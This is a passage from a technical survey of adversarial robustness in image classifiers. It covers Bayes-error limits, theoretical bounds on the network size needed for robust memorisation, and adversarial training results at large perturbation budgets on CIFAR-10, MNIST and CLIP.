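The 82% is a weaker limit than it seems. Zhang and Evans took the 0.17 from existing networks, so the estimate doesn't cover classifiers that make different kinds of mistakes. They also searched for the error region with a heuristic that builds it from boxes, and a better search could raise the limit, as it did for Prescott and colleagues.

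Another of their experiments suggests that ambiguous images account for few failures. They let a robust network skip the 2% of test images with an uncertainty above 0.7. Its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on all the skipped images. So the network had failed on most of the skipped images, but they made up only a small share of its failures.

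### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a distribution on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label, −1 or +1, except in a small share of cases where it has the wrong sign. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean r for one class and −r for the other.

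Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 3,071 weak features with a standard deviation of 1 and an r of 0.05. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them identifies the class 99.7% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can shift every weak feature by 2r, from the mean of one class to the mean of the other. A classifier that uses the average is then wrong 99.7% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

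Yang and colleagues argue that this doesn't describe image datasets. Normal distributions have no outer limit, so the two classes overlap and no distance separates them. The result also holds only at budgets of at least 2r, while the usual budgets are well below the separation radius of real datasets.

They are right that the example doesn't prove a trade-off for photographs, but measured distances can't rule one out either. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the distribution above, the closest two of different classes would be almost 4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly 40 times the budget, because with thousands of random features, at least one almost always differs a lot. The sample would look better separated than CIFAR-10, and a classifier that memorised it would be perfectly robust on it, but no classifier could exceed 95% under attack on new examples. The r in this example also differs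 from the separation radius. It measures how far each feature's average shifts between classes, while the separation radius measures how close individual examples come. The example would be relevant to photographs if they contain many weak features that an attacker can reverse, but we can't tell whether they do from the distances between images.

### Overlapping classes

When classes overlap, the Bayes error is above zero even without an attack, and an attack adds to it by pushing more images into the overlap. For example, if two equally common classes have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means that are 4 apart, the best boundary lies halfway between the means and gives an error of 2.3%. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, an attacker can move every example 1 unit closer to the boundary, which raises the error to 16%. A budget of 2 raises it to 50%.

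For photographs, human labels roughly show how much the classes overlap without an attack. In CIFAR-10H, more than 80% of images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, and about 2% have one above 0.7. The Bayes error on clean CIFAR-10 images is therefore probably no more than a few per cent, though people may disagree about a small, blurry image for reasons other than true ambiguity.

A limit at a larger budget also requires the probabilities of images between those in the dataset. If the method in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* spreads probability evenly around each image, it creates almost no overlap in so many dimensions. Two images whose values all differ by 1/255 would share only about 10⁻⁸⁶ of their perturbation regions at a budget of 8/255. An attacker needs only one shared image, but the Bayes error depends on how much probability the regions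 share. A substantial limit must therefore come mainly from the term the method adds for neighbouring images, or from a density between images that is assumed and that no existing dataset can test.

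## How large a network must be as the budget approaches the separation radius

For any finite set of images, some classifier is perfectly robust at budgets below the separation radius r. The one that Yang and colleagues constructed stores every image, so a network may need to be very large to represent it. Several theorems estimate how many weights a network needs and how that number grows with the budget.

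### Robust memorisation

A network memorises a dataset if it labels every image in it correctly, and robustly memorises it if it also gives the same label to every perturbed version of each image within the budget. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study how many weights robust memorisation takes at each value of the robustness ratio ρ, the budget divided by r.

The required network size depends on the budget and the separation radius r only through their ratio ρ, because rescaling the images doesn't change the size of the network. Suppose a network robustly memorises some images at a budget of 0.05. Doubling every pixel value doubles all distances, including r. Halving the first layer's weights on the pixel values then gives the same outputs as before, so the network is now robust at a budget of 0.10. The ratio ρ and the number of weights stay the same.

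Robust memorisation is possible for every ρ below 1. At ρ = 1, the perturbation regions of two images of different classes touch. A network's output varies continuously with the image, so it can't take two different values where the regions meet.

### How many weights are enough

The theorems concern ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. Let N be the number of images and d the number of values in each. Memorising the images' labels without robustness takes only about √N weights, plus d for the connections to the input. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, √N is about 224. This few weights are enough only because each weight may have a great many digits.

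Kim and colleagues prove that these numbers of weights are enough for robust memorisation in the ℓ2 norm, apart from constant and logarithmic factors:

| Range of ρ | Sufficient number of weights | Upper end of the range for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | 0.00000007 |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) | 0.0036 |
| from there to 1 | N d² ρ⁴ | 1 |

In the lowest range, robustness needs no extra weights, but the budgets are far too small to matter. The middle range is also limited to small budgets, up to an ℓ2 norm of 0.005 for CIFAR-10, a hundredth of the customary 0.5. Its guarantee is weaker too, because the network may be wrong on a tiny share of the points in each perturbation region, and an attacker could look for those points.

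All budgets of practical interest fall in the highest range. The construction for it works as follows:

1. Project the images from d dimensions onto m dimensions. A suitable projection shrinks the distances between images by a factor of no more than about √(m/d), but it may not shrink the attacker's perturbations at all.
2. Choose m large enough to keep the perturbation regions of different classes apart. This requires m to grow in proportion to ρ²d.
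3. Memorise the projected images robustly with about Nm² weights, using a method that Yu, Gao and Zhang published in 2024. Since m is proportional to ρ²d, the total is proportional to Nd²ρ⁴.

Doubling the budget therefore multiplies the number of weights by 16. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, ρ is 0.36 and the formula gives about 8 billion weights, rising to about 130 billion at a budget of 1. These figures are very rough because the formula omits constants. The earlier bound by Yu, Gao and Zhang was Nd² for every ρ, or about 470 billion weights for CIFAR-10.

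Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, had given a much lower figure of about Nd weights for any ρ below ½ (154 million for CIFAR-10). They count only the connections a network uses, whereas Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices, including zeros. Li and colleagues' network is extremely wide, and most of its possible connections are absent.

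Nd is also the number of pixel values in the whole dataset. A network with about that many connections can store every image, compute each one's distance to a new image, and output the label of the closest. In the ℓ∞ norm, this requires only absolute values and maxima, which ReLU units can compute exactly.

The bounds of Kim and colleagues are of little use for ordinary ℓ∞ budgets, because in that norm they apply only when ρ is below 1/√d. For CIFAR-10, that means a budget below about 0.5/255. The result of Li and colleagues covers a budget of 8/255, where ρ is 0.30, but not 16/255, where ρ is 0.59.

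*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) covers larger ratios of budget to separation. It shows that layers of d + 4 units are enough in the ℓ∞ norm at every budget for which the perturbation regions around differently labelled points cannot overlap. A network can therefore represent the robust classifier, but this construction is impractical because it needs on the order of Nd layers, or about 150 million for CIFAR-10.

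### Why the first layer may have to be wide

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose that N is greater than d, as it is for CIFAR-10. If networks with P weights can robustly memorise every dataset of N images with d values each, then, up to a constant factor, P must be at least

$$d\,(1+\rho^2 d) \;+\; \sqrt{N}\,\min\{\sqrt{d},\,(1-\rho^2)^{-1/2}\}$$

The first term comes from the width of the first layer (its number of units), and the second comes from counting how many different labellings a network of a given size can produce. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, the first term rises to 9.4 million as ρ approaches 1, while the second never exceeds about 12,400.

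The argument about width uses an artificial dataset:

1. One image has the value 0 everywhere and belongs to class A. Each of d other images has a single value of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and belongs to class B. All of the class B images are at distance 1 from the class A image, so r is ½.
2. A first layer with m units computes m weighted sums. If m is less than d, some changes to an image leave all these sums the same, and the later layers can't detect them.
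3. An attacker can move the class A image and a class B image by the budget each. If the two perturbed images then differ only by an undetectable change, the network gives both the same answer and is wrong about one. This happens if an undetectable change lies within twice the budget of a class B image. Since r is ½, twice the budget is simply ρ.
4. The squared distances from the d class B images to the nearest undetectable changes add up to at most m. At least one of these distances is therefore no greater than √(m/d). The network is safe only if ρ is at most √(m/d), so m must be at least ρ²d.

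In the ℓ∞ norm, a single undetectable direction is enough to defeat the network once ρ exceeds ½. When that direction is scaled so that its largest value is ½, it differs from the class B image whose 1 is in the same position by exactly ½ there and by at most ½ in every other position. For ratios above ½, the first layer therefore needs at least d units whenever N is greater than d. Yu, Gao and Zhang had proved this only for ratios of at least 0.8.

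These results limit how broadly the title of Egosi and colleagues' paper can be read. Their proof that a width proportional to the logarithm of N is enough covers only small ratios, up to roughly 1/√d. Their lower bound is also very weak at practical sizes. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it rules out only widths of 1 and 2, while the bound of Kim and colleagues rules out every width below 406.

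### The numbers for CIFAR-10

With r at about 27/255, the ℓ∞ bounds give these minimum sizes for a fully connected first layer, in which every unit has its own weight for every input value:

| ℓ∞ budget | ρ | Width that some dataset requires | Weights in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.15 | 67 | 0.2 million |
| 8/255 | 0.30 | 269 | 0.8 million |
| 12/255 | 0.44 | 605 | 1.9 million |
| 16/255 | 0.59 | 3,072 | 9.4 million |

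The requirement jumps at a budget of about 13.5/255, where ρ passes ½.

The table describes the worst dataset with as many images, as many values per image and the same r as CIFAR-10, not CIFAR-10 itself. In the proof, most images in that dataset are black except for one bright value. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so a narrower layer might well keep CIFAR-10's classes apart. Nobody has determined the smallest network that can robustly memorise CIFAR-10.

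The width requirement is also easy for ordinary image networks to meet. Most are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Sixteen filters of 3 by 3 pixels produce 16,384 outputs from a CIFAR-10 image, more than five times the required 3,072. The layer has only 432 weights because it reuses them across positions. The jump at ρ = ½ therefore gives no reason to expect such networks to fail at 16/255.

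### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, also arrive at Nd weights, but they start from noisy labels. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, here the greatest change in a network's output per unit of ℓ2 distance. Take N random examples with d values each and networks with p weights of limited size. With high probability, every such network f whose mean squared error on the examples is below the noise level satisfies

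$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, η is how far the network's error is below σ², and c stands for constant and logarithmic factors. A network needs about N weights to fit the examples without regard to smoothness, and about Nd to fit them with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with d.

The proof is easiest to follow for random labels of −1 and +1:

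1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the function's output is close to its average for almost all of them. It can't easily be −1 on half the examples and +1 on the other half, so the probability that it fits all N labels is at most about e^(−Nd/L²).
2. Networks with p weights of limited size can compute only about e^p noticeably different functions.
3. For one of these functions to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about Nd/L².

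Label noise is essential to this result. If the labels followed a simple, smooth rule, a small network could compute it and the lower bound would not hold. The law therefore describes how large a network must be to memorise the random part of the labels smoothly. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, and a classifier doesn't have to reproduce them to do well on new images. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of a task as noise, which for MNIST would be an error of a couple of per cent, but they haven't proved that the law holds for this kind of noise. They also point out that the law doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

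The value of d is just as uncertain. If images lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and isoperimetry holds on that surface, then d in the law is the surface's dimension. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assume between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, which gives 1 to 10 million weights. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST rose sharply at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million.

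For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume 14 million images and an effective dimension about one hundredth of the number of pixel values. The law then requires 10 to 100 billion weights, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call the comparison highly speculative, and it depends heavily on the inputs. The usual ImageNet training set has only about 1.3 million images, and one published estimate of its intrinsic dimension is about 40. These figures give roughly 50 million weights, fewer than the existing networks had. Bubeck and Sellke warn that such estimates of intrinsic dimension may be too low for this purpose, because a small surface behaves as if it had more dimensions.

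Later work has changed some of the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker bound of √(N/p) for any distribution, so about N weights might be enough for some data. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to the losses commonly used for classification. The law needs a limit on the size of the weights in general, because Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate it. For two-layer ReLU networks, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law without that limit, up to a logarithmic factor.

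Even if its assumptions hold for photographs, the law doesn't limit robust accuracy at any particular budget. It bounds the Lipschitz constant, which is the network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and that slope may occur far from any photograph. The law also concerns the ℓ2 norm and the fit to training examples, while benchmarks usually measure accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks.

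### Robustness on new images

A network that robustly memorises its training images may still fail on others. Li and colleagues prove that robustness on a whole distribution can require a network whose size grows exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the two classes.

The example is a grid of points in d − 1 dimensions. The last coordinate places each point slightly above or below ½, and this determines its class. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate makes no errors on unmodified points. But a tiny perturbation can move any point's last coordinate to exactly ½, and the network must then determine the class from the point's position in the grid. Since the classes are arbitrary, it needs something like a lookup table with an entry for every grid point. With CIFAR-10's number of dimensions and smallest distance, the grid has about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ points. A network that is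 too small has a robust error above some fixed constant, however small the budget.

Li and colleagues infer that trained networks may have low robust accuracy on new images because the networks are too small, and they doubt that training methods are the cause. The theorem is weak support for this because it shows only that some labelling of the grid is hard. For such a labelling, no realistic amount of data would help either, since knowing the class of one point doesn't help predict the class of another. Photographs in the same class, such as frogs, have far more in common. Another theorem in the paper shows that if separation between classes is the only assumption, even classification without any attack can require exponential size. Networks of ordinary size classify clean photographs well, so photographs must have structure that these worst cases lack.

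Li and colleagues therefore also consider data on a k-dimensional surface, where k is much smaller than d. The sufficient network size then grows roughly exponentially with k instead of d, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. This result covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, whereas ordinary attacks can leave it.

They prove a lower bound that also grows exponentially with k, but it has little force at the distances measured in real datasets. In the ℓ∞ norm, the required size is proportional to

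$$\left(2r\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}$$

This exceeds 1 only if k is greater than (2r)²d, which is about 138 for CIFAR-10 and 426 for MNIST. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 dimensions for MNIST, so the bound places essentially no requirement on network size for that dataset.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) links robust memorisation of a training set to robust accuracy on the distribution. If memorising the set robustly is much harder than just memorising it, robust accuracy on the distribution has an upper limit that may be low, or robustness on the training set fails to carry over to new data. How much harder robust memorisation is for photographs remains unknown.

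### Networks trained with the test images

Yang and colleagues directly tested what ordinary networks can represent by training some with access to the test images. For MNIST, they used a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they used a wide residual network with 40 layers and about 56 million weights, at a budget of 8/255.

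The training method was robust self-training without its usual unlabelled images. Its loss is the loss on the original image plus twice the loss on a perturbed version. Training took 40 passes through the data on MNIST and 60 on the other two datasets. The networks classified at least 99.99% of the clean test images correctly, and at least 99.9% under PGD.

These results suggest that networks for classifying photographs can be much smaller than the theoretical bounds imply. The CIFAR-10 network has far fewer weights than the billions in Kim and colleagues' upper bound. The SVHN result is more striking because its budget of 8/255 gives a ρ of 0.67, well above the threshold of ½.

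The experiment also shows that gradient-based training can find suitable weights when the training data includes the test images. At these budgets, neither network size nor optimisation prevents high robust accuracy on the test set. Without the test images, the same kind of training reached only about 42% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment at larger budgets, so for CIFAR-10 it shows what a network can represent only up to a ρ of about 0.30. At larger ℓ2 budgets, the networks of Dai and colleagues failed even on their own training images. The theorems can't establish whether those networks were too small or whether training failed to find a solution they could represent.

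## What happens when networks are trained and attacked at larger budgets

Adversarial training at a larger budget, the most direct way to make a network robust at that budget, works poorly on CIFAR-10. Addepalli and colleagues used several methods to train a ResNet-18, a common network of moderate size, at 8/255 and at 16/255. The table gives each network's accuracy without an attack and under GAMA-PGD, a strong 100-step version of PGD.

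| Method | Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 30.84% | 15.77% |
| Standard adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 36.95% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.63% | 33.32% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.64% | 20.24% | 10.10% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 33.47% | 19.66% |
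| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.85% | 27.06% | 15.92% |

With standard adversarial training, the larger budget lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and raised accuracy under the 16/255 attack by 11 points. Of the images the network still classified correctly without an attack, 41% withstood the attack, up from 19%.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the training loss into two parts:

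$$L(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. The first term is the usual loss on the unmodified image. The second term is large if some permitted perturbation changes the network's output, whether or not that output was correct. The weight β sets the importance of stability relative to clean accuracy.

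Training TRADES at 16/255 lowered its accuracy at every budget, including 16/255, where it fell by almost half. Nothing improved, so this can't be a trade-off. AWP, which adds small worst-case changes to the weights during TRADES training, also got worse at every budget, so the TRADES loss itself is a likely cause. One weakness is that its attack raises D instead of the usual loss, so it finds less damaging perturbations. But when Addepalli and colleagues made a similar swap in a method of their own, accuracy at 16/255 fell by only 1.6 points, so there must be another cause as well.

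### Why training stalls

According to Shaeiri and colleagues, the main problem is that the loss stops falling very early in training. On MNIST it barely falls at budgets above about 0.35, and they saw the same at large budgets on CIFAR-10. Their MNIST network at a budget of 0.4 learned only when it started from robust weights, which shows that training can fail even when a good solution exists. Starting from the weights of a non-robust network didn't work.

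To see why the starting point matters, they drew a straight line between a network's weights before and after training and computed the loss under attack at points along it:

1. At small budgets and with random starting weights, the loss curve along the line was roughly bowl-shaped, so gradient descent could roll down it.
2. At larger budgets, the curve was no longer bowl-shaped, and low-loss weights were harder to reach from the random start.
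3. When training started from weights that were already robust at 0.3, the curve was close to a bowl again. The loss at 0.3 also stayed low along the whole line, so the search seems to stay among weights that are robust at the smaller budget.

These plots are suggestive but weak evidence, because a network has a vast number of weights and a single line through the space of possible weights can miss easier paths.

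Training at 16/255 also doesn't always stall. Addepalli and colleagues' network started from random weights at that budget and still reached 26.73%, so on CIFAR-10 whether training stalls depends on the network and the training settings. In the ℓ2 norm, Bhagoji and colleagues' training stopped converging at budgets above 1.5, even though few of the images could have been in conflict.

Addepalli and colleagues emphasize conflicting labels more. In their example, a perturbation of 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, but standard training still uses the label "frog". To fit that label, a network has to ignore features that distinguish frogs from deer, which should lower its clean accuracy. How much of the damage this explains depends on how many training images are affected, and nobody has counted them at 16/255.

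### Brief fine-tuning and growing budgets

Shaeiri and colleagues based a training method on their finding about starting weights. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-50 at a budget of 8/255 for 150 passes through the data, then raised it and trained for five more passes. The table gives accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack.

| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
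| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Five passes at 16/255 nearly doubled the accuracy at that budget. At 32/255 the method mostly failed. The network classified only a third of the clean images correctly, and its 16% accuracy under attack is little better than the 10% expected from guessing. All the accuracies under attack are probably somewhat too high, since PGD alone is a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

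They also tried raising the budget gradually. On MNIST, they started at zero, added 0.01 after every pass and stopped when the loss suddenly jumped. This gave 91% at a budget of 0.4, slightly better than fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, they tried several schedules, including linear and exponential ones, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

Another approach weakens the attack during training. Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT) stops the attack on an image once the network has misclassified it a set number of times. Adversarial Training with Early Stopping (ATES) stops once a wrong class leads by a set margin. Both allow stronger attacks as training goes on. Addepalli and colleagues tested these methods, fine-tuning, and their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, on their ResNet-18. They attacked the networks with GAMA-PGD and with Square Attack, the gradient-free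 part of AutoAttack.

| Method, trained at up to 16/255 | Clean | GAMA-PGD at 16/255 | Square Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 64.93% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| ATES | 66.78% | 26.50% | 32.55% |
| Fine-tuning from 8/255 | 72.04% | 23.01% | 30.21% |
| FAT | 75.27% | 22.93% | 29.47% |
| Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training | 80.24% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

None of the remedies beat standard training under GAMA-PGD at 16/255, but they did recover clean accuracy. The best one gained 15 points of clean accuracy and lost 4 points under attack. A user would probably prefer that network, but it doesn't raise the highest robust accuracy at this budget.

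### Two kinds of training image

Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training is an attempt to remove the label conflict. "Oracle" here means the human label. Ideally, the network would keep its answer when people still see the original class and change it when they don't. Asking people about millions of perturbed images during training is impractical, so Addepalli and colleagues use two attacks, each meant to produce one kind of image. For a maximum budget of 16/255, training goes as follows:

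1. Keep the budget at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then raise it steadily so that it reaches 16/255 in the last pass.
2. Until the budget reaches 12/255, attack each image in the usual way and train the network to give the same output for the original and the perturbed image. Addepalli and colleagues assume that people rarely notice changes of this size.
3. Above 12/255, alternate between the two kinds of image.
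4. For an image that may look like another class, run an attack with a budget of at least 16/255, then cut the perturbation back to the current budget. The target is a blend of the network's output for the original and its output for the fully perturbed image. The original's share of the blend falls from 100% to 80%.
5. For an image that should keep its class, run an attack that raises the loss but pays a penalty for visible change. The target is the network's output for the original.

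Every step also includes the usual loss on the unmodified image. The fourth step can use the network's own output in place of a human label because attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that people find meaningful. The penalty in the fifth step is LPIPS, a distance that compares the features a network computes for two images instead of their pixels. Addepalli and colleagues compute these features with a running average of the network they are training, because an ordinary network's features couldn't separate the two kinds of image.

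They also trained versions without some of these parts, which makes it possible to see where the gains come from:

| Version | Clean | GAMA-PGD at 8/255 | GAMA-PGD at 16/255 | Square Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget fixed at 16/255, one kind of image | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Growing budget, one kind of image | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Growing budget, two kinds of image | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

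Growing the budget during training recovered 5.5 points of clean accuracy, while using the two kinds of image recovered 3.1. Shaeiri and colleagues had tried a growing budget on CIFAR-10 without success. It may have worked here because the rest of the training recipe was better. Raising the budget from the first pass gave almost the same result, so the initial pause at 4/255 doesn't explain the success.

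Using two kinds of image also lowered accuracy at 16/255. Some of that loss is intended, because the network should change its prediction when a frog has been turned into a deer. But accuracy also fell by almost a percentage point under Square Attack, whose images Addepalli and colleagues consider to keep their class. The label conflict is therefore real but seems to be a modest part of the problem at this budget.

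Results on image contrast give the conflict explanation some further support. Addepalli and colleagues show that people can still recognise high-contrast images under large perturbations, while low-contrast images start to look like other classes at much smaller ones. Their method outperformed AWP by the most on high-contrast images, where a perturbation is least likely to have changed the class. However, they judged the human labels by eye and did not run a study with independent labellers.

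A larger network, WideResNet-34-10, reached 85.32% clean accuracy with the same method, and 26.57% under AutoAttack at 16/255. Against Square Attack combined with RayS, another gradient-free attack, it reached 35.31%. So the gradient-free attacks alone made the network misclassify half of all test images, beyond those it already got wrong without an attack. If those perturbations do preserve the human label, most of the shortfall at 16/255 doesn't come from perturbations that change what an image shows. It can't come from conflicts between CIFAR-10's training images either, since ρ is only 0.59 at this budget.

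### Accuracy as the budget grows

AutoAttack results for the same method on other datasets also fall steeply:

| Dataset and network | Clean | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.32% | 58.04% (8/255) | 26.57% (16/255) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 65.73% | 30.35% (8/255) | 12.01% (16/255) |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 82.98% | 59.31% (8/255) | 31.78% (16/255) |
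| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 94.61% | 77.96% (4/255) | 33.63% (12/255) |

The steep fall also occurs on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with images of 160 by 160 pixels, so it isn't limited to tiny images. It occurs under the ℓ2 norm as well. The CIFAR-10 network, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, scored 64.08% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 34.54% at a budget of 1.

Those curves are for single networks, and a network trained for each budget should do better at the larger ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for a small CIFAR-10 network at four increasing noise levels. With ten-step PGD training, accuracy fell from 46.95% at the lowest level to 33.30%, 22.29% and 11.48%, the last of which is close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

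On CIFAR-100, the thesis also tested N-FGSM, a training method that adds random noise and takes one gradient step, so it needs less compute than PGD training. N-FGSM came within about a point of PGD training at the first three levels (10.30% against 10.93% at the third), but at the highest level it fell to zero while PGD training kept 4.13%. Training at larger budgets therefore requires stronger attacks, which take more compute.

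### The records in 2026

Published robustness records are for the usual budgets. RobustBench ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it ranks a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues first, with 42.67% robust accuracy at the same budget and 75.22% on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network's training data included 300 million synthetic images, and the CIFAR-100 network's included 50 million. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same two leaders.

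*VanillaBench*, which ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, lists higher figures for both datasets, 75.28% and 44.78%. Both come from networks with MeanSparse, an add-on that removes small variations in a trained network's features. When testers adapted their attack to MeanSparse, the figures fell to 73.10% and 42.25%, slightly below the scores of the same networks without it.

MeanSparse also has the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet in *VanillaBench*, 62.12% at 4/255, with a clean accuracy of 78.80%. The 62.12% also comes from AutoAttack and may be a little high, given the results on the other two datasets. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier in the comparison reaches 91% on clean images.

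Progress seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* appeared in July 2026, and the newest network it found on RobustBench dates from 2024. All four RobustBench tracks it covers use the usual budgets, so there is no comparable record at 16/255. The leading CIFAR-10 network is almost 16 points better than the much smaller WideResNet-34-10 at 8/255, so it would probably also beat that network's 26.57% at 16/255, though a score at one budget doesn't determine the score at another.

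### Vision-language models

Models that connect images with text are still trained and attacked at much smaller budgets. The most studied is CLIP, which learned from over 400 million images and their captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a short description of each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. It can do this even for datasets it wasn't trained on.

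Training CLIP from scratch on perturbed images would take a great deal of computation, so researchers fine-tune the pretrained model. Most use labelled ImageNet photographs, but Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, used a million captioned images from the web. They perturbed each image by up to 1/255 in two steps and trained the model to match it with its caption, adding penalties for drifting too far from the original model.

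| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet labels (TeCoA) | 51.35% | 32.17% | 16.57% | 2.49% |
| Fine-tuned on captions | 55.84% | 37.74% | 20.35% | 3.98% |

These are averages over 14 datasets under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 alone, the caption-trained model scored 50.15% at 1/255, far below what specialised networks achieve at 8/255. The comparison is a bit unfair to CLIP, which wasn't trained on CIFAR-10 as those networks were. The models with near-zero accuracy at 4/255 had trained only at 1/255, so their results don't show what fine-tuning at 4/255 could achieve.

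### MNIST and similar datasets

On MNIST, networks have withstood attacks at large budgets for years, but only at budgets close to those they trained on. Shaeiri and colleagues tested a network trained at 0.3, which scored 91% at that budget but only 15% at 0.4. Their own fine-tuned network scored 94% and 90% at the same budgets. It was also more robust in the ℓ2 norm, which it hadn't trained for, scoring about 60% at a budget of 5, compared with 30% for a network trained at 0.3.

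Distances between images don't explain why MNIST is so much easier than CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, some training images conflict, and Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations of this size change how people label many digits. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, no training images conflict, yet networks do far worse than on MNIST.

A simple model from Shaeiri and colleagues suggests a better explanation. Suppose each class has a template of black and white pixels, and each pixel of an image matches its class's template with some fixed probability above one half. Like the classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues describe, the best classifier rounds every pixel. It then picks the template that matches more pixels. At any budget below 0.5, the lowest possible error is the same with or without an attack. On MNIST, a network can learn something close to this rule. Colour photographs contain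 many shades between the extremes, so rounding them would destroy much of the picture.

Datasets with the same format as MNIST can be difficult. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested networks on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. An adversarially trained LeNet (a small convolutional network) scored 28.0% at a budget of 40/255, about half the 0.3 usually used for MNIST.

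Kernel logistic regression, an older kind of classifier, scored 73.4% without any adversarial training. It measures how similar a new image is to each training image and adds up these similarities with learned weights. If the figure is right, most of the LeNet's failures at 40/255 aren't due to a limit in the data. The kernel classifier was robust, but its clean accuracy was lower than that of almost all the others. Kernel methods did less well on CIFAR-10. In tests on pairs of classes, they beat simple fully connected networks by up to 4%, but LeNets were more robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

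The 73.4% also needs some caution because it is the lower of two results from attacks that use the same loss, PGD and a single component of AutoAttack. Another classifier with the same similarity measure but a different training loss kept only 12.5%. Yadav and colleagues did check for misleading gradients with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs, and found no sign of them in the classifier that kept 73.4%.

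### High scores from weak attacks

At very large budgets, we can sometimes tell that a score is wrong. Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image grey, so the network should only have been able to guess. It scored 80% against the PGD attack used in its training. The score fell to 30% when the attack took 1,000 smaller steps, and to between 14% and 20% when it took 2,000 steps and used the size of the gradient as well as its sign. The stronger attacks made no significant difference to the network trained at 0.4.

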